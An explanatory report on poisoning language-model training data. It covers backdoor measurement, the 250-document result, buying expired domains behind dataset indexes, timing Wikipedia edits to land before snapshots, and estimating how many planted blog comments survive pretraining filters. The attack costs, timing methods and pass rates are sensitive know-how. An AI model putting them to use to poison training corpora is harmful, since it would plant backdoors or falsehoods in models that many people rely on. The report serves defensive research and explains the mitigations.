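# Data Poisoning in Pretraining and Fine-Tuning: Access, Cost and the Number of Poisoned Examples

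## How language models are trained and what data poisoning means

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples to make a machine-learning model behave the way the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be poisoned at two stages of training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of words, most of which come from the public web. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on much smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

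Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning is clearly the better target for an attacker. Almost anyone can publish a web page, but one page is a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus of billions. Each example makes up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set, but fewer people can change that data. Comparing the two requires some knowledge of what happens at each step of training and where the data comes from.

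### From web text to assistant

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them in small steps.

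Most companies keep their training data private. One of the fullest public records of how language models are trained comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the institute released the data, code and intermediate versions. The models went through a common sequence of training stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model that went through the same main stages in the same order, starting with pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens.

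In pretraining, the developer gives the model long stretches of text and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. No one labels the text. The model learns whatever regularities the text contains, and the procedure treats a sentence from an attacker's page the same way as one from a physics paper. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web and distributes free copies, supply 76 percent of the tokens. Academic PDFs supply 14 percent, code from GitHub 7 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

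Developers filter raw web text heavily before training a model on it. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They dropped pages that were from blocklisted addresses, too short, too long, repetitive, full of spam phrases or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each document for quality, and the team left out low-scoring documents and repeated the best ones up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents ended up in the training mix, one in eighty of those at the start. In a pipeline like this, a thousand identical copies of a planted page would be reduced to one, but a planted page with a high score could appear several times in the training data.

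Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, for a given amount of computation, a language model performs best when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, named after their model Chinchilla, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. Recent open models use far more text. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 170. The large poisoning experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used the Chinchilla ratio, with some runs at half and double that amount. A real model of the same size may well train on far more clean text per poisoned document than the models in those experiments did.

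Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, generally does not yet suit practical applications. Some recipes then add a shorter stage called midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic text, much of it written by other language models. One set, for example, consists of Reddit discussions that a model rewrote as quiz questions. About 6 percent of the mix was instruction data, the question-and-answer material normally used in fine-tuning, so pretraining and fine-tuning overlap somewhat in practice. A last base-model stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens trained the models to handle long documents.

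Everything after that is post-training, which has three steps in Olmo 3. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by predicting the next token, but from prompts paired with good answers. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on 2.27 million such examples. The prompts came mostly from public collections, and other models wrote most of the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses an older recipe as its illustration, the one for OpenAI's InstructGPT. That recipe used a small set of high-quality, ideal responses, and people wrote the comparisons for the next step.

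The next step, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 pairs for the reasoning model, taking the better answer in each pair from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the result with a reference answer; for code, it runs tests; and for open-ended conversation, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The reasoning model's set for this step contained 104,869 prompts. Because the model learns from its own answers, an attacker at this step can't plant a written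 answer for it to copy, but could tamper with the prompts, reference answers and tests.

Pretraining uses far more data than the steps that follow it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that all of Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the total. Building the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on as many as 1,024 processors, which would cost some 2.75 million dollars at market rates. The base model accounted for 47 of those days. A developer who finds poison in a fine-tuning set can clean the set and repeat a few days' work. Doing the same for a pretraining corpus would take much longer, because the base model would have to be trained again.

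### Poisoning and the attacks that resemble it

Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, the United States standards agency, define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. The attacker does not need access to the developer's computers or any knowledge of the model's design. The developer collects the planted examples along with the other data and trains the model on them.

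Model poisoning requires control of the model. An attacker might tamper with a model's weights and then offer it for download, so that companies build products on it. The outcome can look the same as data poisoning, since either method can leave a hidden behaviour in the weights. But an attacker who poisons data has to get examples past filters and hope that training has the intended effect, while one who controls the weights can test the result and try again before releasing the model.

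Prompt injection happens after training. An application typically combines its designer's instructions with text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page, and the model receives all of it as one stream. An attacker can therefore put instructions into the outside text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field.

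Prompt injection and the poisoning of pretraining data are easy to confuse because both can start with a doctored web page. They differ in when the model processes the page. If a chatbot opens it during a conversation, the model's weights don't change, and the influence ends when the text is no longer in the model's input. If a crawler saves the page and a developer later trains a model on it, any effect is stored in the weights and is present wherever that model is used, including by people who never visit the page.

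### Backdoors, and how researchers measure them

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a cooking assistant on 10,000 examples, each a question with an answer, and an attacker has inserted 50 of them. In those 50, the question mentions a copper teapot and the answer rhymes. The other 9,950 answers are ordinary prose. After training, the assistant gives sensible advice in prose unless someone mentions a copper teapot, in which case it answers in rhyme.

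The planted behaviour is a *backdoor*, and the phrase that sets it off is the *trigger*. The *poison count* is 50. The *poison rate* is 0.5 percent of examples, but it would be about 1 percent of tokens if the poisoned examples were twice as long as the rest, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit. To measure the *attack success rate*, a tester might write 200 new questions that contain the trigger and count the rhyming answers. If 180 answers rhyme, the rate is 90 percent.

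An attacker needs a backdoor to go unnoticed as well as to have a high success rate. An assistant that rhymed all the time would score 100 percent, but the developer would notice within minutes. Souly and colleagues therefore report two further measures in some of their experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong phrase, such as "copper kettle". When all three measures are high, routine testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because testers have no reason to ask about copper teapots.

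Poisoning does not require a trigger. If the 50 planted answers had recommended cinnamon in every soup, the attacker would have been trying to bias the assistant's advice in a way visible to every user who asks about soup. Much of the experimental literature is nevertheless about backdoors, partly because they are hard to spot and partly because experimenters can cleanly compare the model's behavior with and without the trigger.

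Some backdoors are hard to evaluate by counting successes. In their main pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and they measured its effect by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and 50 means that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the text that their models generated with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

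### Why count and rate come apart

Describing the poisoned data as 50 examples or as 0.5 percent makes little difference in the cooking example, but the distinction matters a great deal at the scale of real training. An attacker who needed to control 0.1 percent of the data would need about 3.9 million of Olmo 3's pretraining documents, but only about 2,300 of its supervised fine-tuning examples. An attacker who needed 250 poisoned items, whatever the size of the dataset, would need one in 15 million pretraining documents or one in 9,000 fine-tuning examples.

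Earlier studies of pretraining mostly assumed the first kind of attacker and fixed the percentage of training data that was poisoned. Under that assumption, large models look safer than small ones because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. Their 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all, which made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. It takes an experiment, or a good theory of learning, to determine whether the larger model's extra clean text protects it.

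A comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning as targets has to establish who can write to the data and what it costs to get an example in, keep it there until the developer collects the data, and get it past filtering. It also has to establish how many poisoned examples the attack takes, whether that number rises with the amount of clean data, and whether the planted behaviour lasts. This last property, persistence, depends on how much training follows the poisoned stage. A backdoor planted in Olmo 3's pretraining data would have had to survive 100 billion tokens of midtraining, the long-document stage, more than two million supervised examples, the preference pairs and the reinforcement learning, while one planted in the preference pairs would have had to survive only the reinforcement learning.

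## Measurements of access: changing the web pages that datasets are built from

Hundreds of papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker can already alter the training set, and study the damage that follows. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023), presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examines whether an outsider could gain that access. It assumes an attacker with little money, modest skill and no inside knowledge, who can change what a small number of web addresses return. It also assumes that everyone who builds or downloads the dataset behaves honestly.

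"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes two attacks. Split-view poisoning works on datasets that maintainers publish as lists of web addresses, mostly collections of captioned images. Frontrunning poisoning works on scheduled copies of sites that anyone can edit. The paper's main example of such a site is Wikipedia, whose text goes into nearly every language model.

### Why some datasets are only lists

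LAION-5B, a well-known dataset for training image models, contains five billion pictures paired with captions. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, so hosting them all would be expensive, and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. Carlini (2023) said in a talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, that the images in a dataset of this size are not distributed.

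Maintainers publish an index instead, which lists the web address and caption of each picture. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a program that visits the addresses and saves whatever comes back. The most popular such program, *img2dataset*, can fetch 100 million addresses in 20 hours on a single machine, according to its page on PyPI, the main public directory of Python software.

The index stays fixed after publication, but a picture on a website may change after the maintainer looked at it. Anyone who downloads the changed picture then trains on something the maintainer never saw. The attacker can change only the pictures, because the captions and the list of entries are in the index.

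The easiest way to get that control is to buy an expired domain name. Domain names are leased, and when a small business closes or a blogger loses interest, the lease lapses and anyone may register the name. The new holder decides what the server returns at all of the old addresses, including those in the index. Every later download of the dataset gets his version of those pages, so he doesn't need to guess when people will download it. Criminals were taking over lapsed domains, such as those of defunct banks, long before doing so could poison training data.

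### What a share of a dataset cost

To measure how much of each dataset was hosted on domains that were for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres in different regions, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned a "name does not exist" response, and then checked that a registrar (a company that sells domain names) was offering it. They left out names held by squatters, who register lapsed domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter tends to be slow and expensive. They ranked the remaining domains by images per dollar, using Google Domains prices from July 2023, and worked down the ranking until a given budget ran out.

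For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or of COYO-700M, another large collection of captioned images. An attacker with a larger budget would get less per dollar, because the best-value purchases would be made first. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M, about five times as much for nearly seventeen times the money.

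The table below gives the figures for the ten original datasets and for three that appeared after the paper's first release. PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face link photographs to the names of people, mostly celebrities. Falcon RefinedWeb is a corpus for training language models, and MMC4-FF and OBELISC mix images with running text. The last two columns are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share for sale at $1,000 | Full downloads a month |
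|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | not measured |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | not measured |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | not measured |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
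| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older datasets have more dead domains, so they look the most exposed by share of pictures but the least exposed by number. A thousand dollars would have bought 0.32 percent of PubFig, about 190 photographs, while 0.01 percent of LAION-2B-en is more than 230,000. Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents suggests that for some attacks on language models the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share.

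New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 30 August 2022, the team found that 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains that cost under 1,000 dollars in total. Collecting the index had taken nearly a year, long enough for the domains of some of the earliest sites to expire.

### Were people still downloading the lists?

Buying an old domain achieves nothing if everyone already has their copy of the dataset. To test whether people were still downloading the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of the ten original datasets: the three available ones that had hosted the most images, and three at random. Their server logged who requested images and answered each request with an ordinary "not found" error, so no one received altered data. In the abstract of a later talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini called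 the attack "trivial" and said it gave control of 0.01 percent of each dataset.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, or six every second. Many came from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading the datasets, so the researchers counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90 percent of the pictures they controlled in a dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of that address's requests to those domains also had to be for pictures in that dataset. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because a user who spread a download over several machines would have failed the test.

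Two further signs strongly suggest that the traffic came from people downloading the dataset. The entries in an index are in random order, yet the requests arrived in that same order, with some users finishing in hours and others taking weeks. Also, 77 percent of the traffic was labeled as coming from one particular 2020 version of the Firefox browser, which is the label the img2dataset program uses by default.

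The billion-image lists had fewer full downloads than some much smaller ones. People tend to use them through subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics, which is drawn almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. An attacker who controls an address in the parent list would also control it in any subset that includes it.

The team also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, one domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every picture. They found no case in LAION-400M, although 183 million of its pictures differed from the originals by August 2022, spread over 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. They inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes,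 and saw nothing malicious. This is reassuring about the two datasets up to 2022, but a small attack could be hidden among so many harmless changes.

### The one model that the team trained

Earlier attacks on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, used datasets of about three million images and let the attacker write the captions too. Someone who buys expired domains can change only the images, and in a much larger dataset. To test whether changing the images was enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M.

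In one test they tried to make the model mislabel a chosen picture. They selected 1,000 entries whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and whose domains were cheap to buy, then replaced all 1,000 pictures with the chosen one, which was unrelated to the word, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on the same picture under a thousand apple captions may learn that it shows an apple. They did this for ten words, spending no more than a notional 1,000 dollars on domains, and the trained model mislabeled six of the ten pictures. In the other test they put harmless pictures under captions that the dataset had flagged as unsafe, to try to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat the pictures as explicit. This worked for nine out of ten.

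The attack used 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. Domains costing $60 in total would have given an attacker control of about forty times as many pictures, although not every picture on the domains for sale has a useful caption.

This is the only training run in the study. The team did not train a language model or train anything on altered Wikipedia text, and it did not change any public dataset. Later papers sometimes cite the study for more than it tested. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites it for the claim that an outsider can implant persistent behaviour by placing content on the web. The measurements support the part about placing content, but Carlini and colleagues did not test whether a planted behaviour outlasts fine-tuning.

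### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia supplied over 75 percent of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5 percent of the Pile, a later collection of text, and far less of Olmo 3's mix. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out that virtually all pretraining mixtures include Wikipedia and that developers often give it extra weight, so its influence may exceed its share of the text.

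Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random moment will nearly always fail. However, Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy the live site and instead offers complete snapshots, known as dumps, for download. A bad edit that is live when the snapshot process copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the website a minute later. An attacker who knows when the article will be copied can make the edit just before then.

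Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's public records to estimate how often this would work. They made no edits because they considered real vandalism unethical.

English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several workers ran in parallel, each copying a block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published live progress reports, so the starting time was public. The workers moved at almost the same pace each time, so a worker that reached an article five hours into one snapshot would probably reach it about five hours into the next.

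The snapshots do not record when each article was copied, so the team estimated the times from Wikipedia's edit history, which records the exact time of every edit. Each article must have been copied after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that does not. This window may be several days wide for a rarely edited page, but a worker copies its articles in order, so the windows of neighbouring articles narrow it. The team combined the windows of all the articles in a block and fitted a straight line through them, which gave an estimate that was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Projecting the estimate forward to the next snapshot added an error of about 30 minutes in most cases. An attacker could therefore predict when a given article would be copied to within about an hour.

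The team then studied how quickly volunteer editors revert bad edits to Wikipedia. They took every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by words that editors often use in their comments, such as "rv". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it and measured the time between the two. About 32 percent of reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit.

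The published estimate of the attacker's success rate is much lower than one might expect when the attacker can predict the copying time to within an hour and volunteers take more than an hour to remove a bad edit a third of the time. The estimate is low because the team counted every doubtful case as a failure. An edit can fail by coming too late, after the worker has copied the article, or too early, so that a volunteer removes it before the worker arrives. Suppose the records show only that the worker copied an article between 14:00 and 14:40. The team counted an edit at 14:10 as too late, although the worker may not have arrived until 14:30. It counted an edit at 13:50 as a success only if the edit survived until 14:40, although the worker may have arrived at 14:01.

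In symbols, let a be the adjustment that the attacker makes to the predicted time, so that he edits a little earlier or later than the prediction. For article i, let bᵢ be 1 if the edit comes no later than the earliest possible copying time and 0 otherwise, and let rᵢ be the probability that somebody reverts it before the latest possible one. The expected share of successful edits over N articles is then at least

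A(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ bᵢ (1 − rᵢ).

The team computed this sum for many values of a. The best value gave 0.065, which is the source of the often-quoted claim that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia.

Nobody could edit all of Wikipedia in a day, and the team expected limits on editing speed and account bans to keep any real attacker far below 6.5 percent. The figure is more useful as the chance that any one well-timed edit succeeds. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 altered articles in a snapshot would have to make about 3,800 edits, which volunteers would surely notice. The odds are much better for a handful of articles, because the attacker could restore the same change each time someone removed it. The team also chose the best value of a with hindsight, which slightly favours the attacker. But the 18 months of data contain only edits that somebody caught, and a false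 but plausible sentence might stay up far longer than obvious vandalism.

The team repeated the calculation for Wikipedias in 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller editions can be more exposed because they take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which keeps the pace of copying steadier. Both make it easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, came out close to English. Some very small ones, including Slovak and Slovenian, got very low estimates, but these may be weak evidence that they are safer. Their articles have so few edits that the time windows stay wide, which lowers the calculated minimum.

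This is more serious for these languages because models depend more on Wikipedia for them. Multilingual BERT was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

### Hashes, and the pictures they throw away

A well-known remedy for split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to put a cryptographic hash of each picture into the index. The hash is a short code calculated from the picture's file. Changing even one pixel gives a different code, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The download program discards any picture whose hash no longer matches.

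Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub included hashes, which gave little protection because few download programs checked them. The maintainers provided no official program, and of the six most popular unofficial ones for each dataset, only one checked the hashes. CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, so most downloaders can now check the hashes if they turn it on.

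Many users may prefer not to check hashes, because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and a smaller copy of a photograph fails the check just as a malicious replacement does. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless, to guard against an attack that nobody had yet seen. LAION's maintainers made checking optional for this reason. Perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike, would keep more of the data, and COYO-700M includes them. But they offer little protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can craft a picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

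A matching hash also shows only that a file is the same one the maintainer collected. If the attacker controlled the page before the maintainer collected from it, the attacker's image will have a valid hash.

The conference's reviewers objected that the paper exposed no fundamental flaw, because the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked this protection, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first released their paper. They compared the attack to SQL injection, which still succeeds because people do not always apply the complete remedy that has existed for years. The reviewers had a point about novelty, but the reply seems decisive on whether outsiders could reach the data.

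### Slower snapshots, and what Wikimedia changed

For Wikipedia, the team proposed that the workers copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could not time an edit to land just before an article was copied. To be sure of success, he would have to keep the edit in place for the whole day. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so by the team's calculation about 90 percent of articles would be safe from a single bad edit. The remaining 10 percent is more than the 6.5 percent the team estimated for the existing system, because it counted more strictly there. A fairer comparison is with the 32 percent of reversions that took over an hour.

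The stronger proposal was to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made during the delay. Of the edits that were eventually reverted, volunteers had undone about 50 percent after five minutes and 90 percent after a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth. Changes by other editors during the delay would be ignored, because an attacker could use them to delete good text. Neither proposal would do much against edits that no one notices, or in languages with few volunteers.

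Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The snapshot system has changed a good deal since then, although Wikimedia's recorded reasons concern reliability. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry on Wikimedia's public engineering tracker, Phabricator, records a decision made at a meeting on 12 January 2026 to drop the mid-month snapshot and to publish files from a new export system beside the old ones. In a reply to The Anome's *SQL metadata files problem*, a complaint about missing files, a developer confirmed that snapshots now start only on the 1st of the month, instead of on the 1st and the 20th. An attacker therefore has half as many opportunities as in 2022, but the snapshot date is still public.

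Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes the internal table from which the new system produces exports. The table holds the current version of every page on every Wikimedia site, and Wikimedia updates it daily. For recent edits, the pipeline draws on a running record of page changes. Engineers supplement this record with a reconciliation step because, as Wikimedia Phabricator notes, no single source guarantees complete or correct data. Wikimedia made the move to guarantee a level of service and retire the old process, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025).

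No worker has to go through the articles by number in such a system, so the method behind the 6.5 percent estimate does not apply to the new files. The new files are not necessarily safer, because a daily update does not hold edits back for review, and a bad edit that is current at the last update before an export would presumably be included. Engineers added SHA-256 hashes to the new files in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can check these hashes to confirm that a file arrived intact, but not to find out whether an article in it was vandalised when the export ran.

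Wikimedia has also kept the old process, although its download page now marks the old text snapshots as deprecated and sends users to the new exports. A developer wrote in the January discussion that there was no plan to remove the job that produces the old file of current articles. If that job still goes through the articles in numerical order, an attacker could predict its timing much as the team did in 2022.

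Developers can also avoid the public schedule by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which supplies bulk copies on a schedule the customer chooses and a live stream of every change. An attacker would then have no published date around which to time edits, and a developer who follows the live stream would receive the volunteers' corrections along with the vandalism.

### Common Crawl, where nobody reverts anything

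Common Crawl, the source of most of Olmo 3's pretraining text, distributes the saved pages themselves, so everyone who downloads a given archive gets the same text. This rules out split-view poisoning in the strict sense. An attacker can still combine elements of both attacks by buying an expired domain that Common Crawl has visited before, because the crawler is likely to come back and save whatever he has put there. There are no volunteers to remove the text, so he can leave it up for as long as he pays for the domain.

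The archive's size gives some protection. The crawl of September and October 2022 covered 3.15 billion pages, and one megabyte of planted text would have been about one part in 400 million. But developers train on filtered selections from the archive, and filtering raises the share of any planted text that gets through. The team calculated that, if the same megabyte got through the filtering for CC-100, a multilingual collection built from Common Crawl, it would make up about 0.001 percent of the English portion and 9.1 percent of the portion for Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

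Hashes and delays don't help much here. Carlini and colleagues point out that the web has no trusted original version to compare a page with, no editor to spot bad changes, and no normal amount of change that would make an unusual one stand out. They suggested that developers might trust an item only if it appears on many separate websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them, but they left the details to future work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) shows that an outsider doesn't need to own a domain, because some pages in a late-2025 crawl let any visitor leave a comment.

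## Measurements of survival: how much planted text reaches a pretraining corpus

A comment under a blog post is public as soon as someone submits it. A language model trains on it only if a crawler saves the page while the comment is still there, the developer's software keeps the comment when it turns the page's code into plain text, and the page then passes the developer's filters.

Graf and colleagues studied open comment pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text planted on the web ends up in the final training corpus.

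### From the comment box to the corpus

HalfLife treats the inclusion probability as a product of three terms:

P(inclusion) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes filtering)

Each of the last two terms is a share of whatever got through the step before.

For the first term, the team sampled Common Crawl's December 2025 archive, which holds 2.16 billion pages according to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). They searched the code of each sampled page for a comment system and found one on 372,883 pages. Of these, 84,429 accepted comments from visitors without an account, which is 3.4 percent of the whole sample.

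The second term concerns extraction, in which a program tries to keep a web page's main text and discard menus, cookie notices and legal boilerplate. Comments are a borderline case, and 71.9 percent of them survived extraction.

For the third term, the team used Dolma 3, the open pipeline that produced Olmo 3's pretraining data. Its rule-based checks kept 28.8 percent of pages, deduplication kept 40.4 percent of those, and quality selection kept 47.1 percent of the remainder, so 5.5 percent of pages passed all three.

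The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their gibberish backdoor, so at this rate an attacker would have to plant about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). The table follows those pages through the pipeline, with rounded counts.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 187,000 |
| Page has an open comment form | 3.4% | 6,300 |
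| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Page passes the rule-based checks | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page survives the removal of copies | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality selection | 47.1% | 250 |

The attack would take less work than the figure of 190,000 pages suggests, because about 180,000 of them have no open form for the attacker to post in. An attacker who started from pages with open forms would need about 6,300 comments, and the December archive alone should contain some 73 million such pages. Wikipedia's volunteers would notice thousands of bad edits, but the 6,300 comments would be scattered over unrelated websites, and no one could see them all.

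Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million attempted pages, or inclusion probabilities from 0.25 percent down to 0.025 percent, so the worked example is towards the end that favours the attacker. The example also assumes that the crawler visits after the comment goes up and before a moderator deletes it. Of the 2.16 billion pages in the December archive, 783 million were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited, so nearly two thirds were return visits. That share doesn't show how soon the crawler will come back to any particular blog.

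Another reason for caution about the number 250 is that the attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments controlled all of each poisoned document. A comment is only a few lines under someone else's article, so 250 pages with planted comments may well have a weaker effect.

### Why the filters let comments through

The filters work on whole pages. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's rules removed 103 billion of the original 253 billion documents for their length, 57 billion for symbols and non-alphabetic text, and 32 billion for repetition within a page. A short comment under a long article barely changes any of these measurements. The quality score also applies to the whole page, so a planted comment gets the same score as the article above it.

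About 5.5 percent of pages with comments passed filtering, compared with 1.2 percent of all the web documents that went into Olmo 3's pipeline. This is probably because a page with a comment section usually has an article on it, while much of the crawl consists of near-empty pages, lists and fragments.

Removing copies can help or hurt an attacker. When the pipeline finds several near-identical versions of a page, it keeps the one the crawler saved last, so an old article with a new comment could displace the clean versions from earlier years. But a later step deletes long passages that recur across different pages, so an attacker who pasted one long comment on many pages would lose most of the copies.

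No step in the pipeline checks whether the text is true. One of the team's test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page carrying it passed every filter. The team also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using the pipeline's results as feedback. The revisions did not significantly increase survival, presumably because survival depends mostly on the host page.

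### A check against text that people really planted

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites because doing so could have harmed the sites and their users. They tested comments on private copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, and confirmed that the text appeared in the saved page and remained after extraction. They therefore calculated the inclusion probability, and nobody has counted planted comments in a finished corpus.

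The closest thing to such a count is in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers a different kind of text, put online by opponents of AI to obstruct crawlers. Some of it came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense, and some from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds them fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers found eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such material. Common Crawl had stored the material from only three of them, a total of 564 distinct documents in the first half of 2026. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned an error for every request, and one displayed its text only after a browser had run a script.

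They then looked for the maze pages in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus made from Common Crawl. They rebuilt FineWeb's filters and ran archived maze pages through them, and 3.0 percent passed. The two crawls they searched held 36 maze pages, so at that rate about one would be expected in the corpus. They found one among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls, and its timestamp matched that of the Common Crawl copy to the second.

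This gives some support to multiplying pass rates, since the prediction was correct on a real corpus. But a single page is weak evidence, because that result would not be surprising even if the true rate were two or three times higher.

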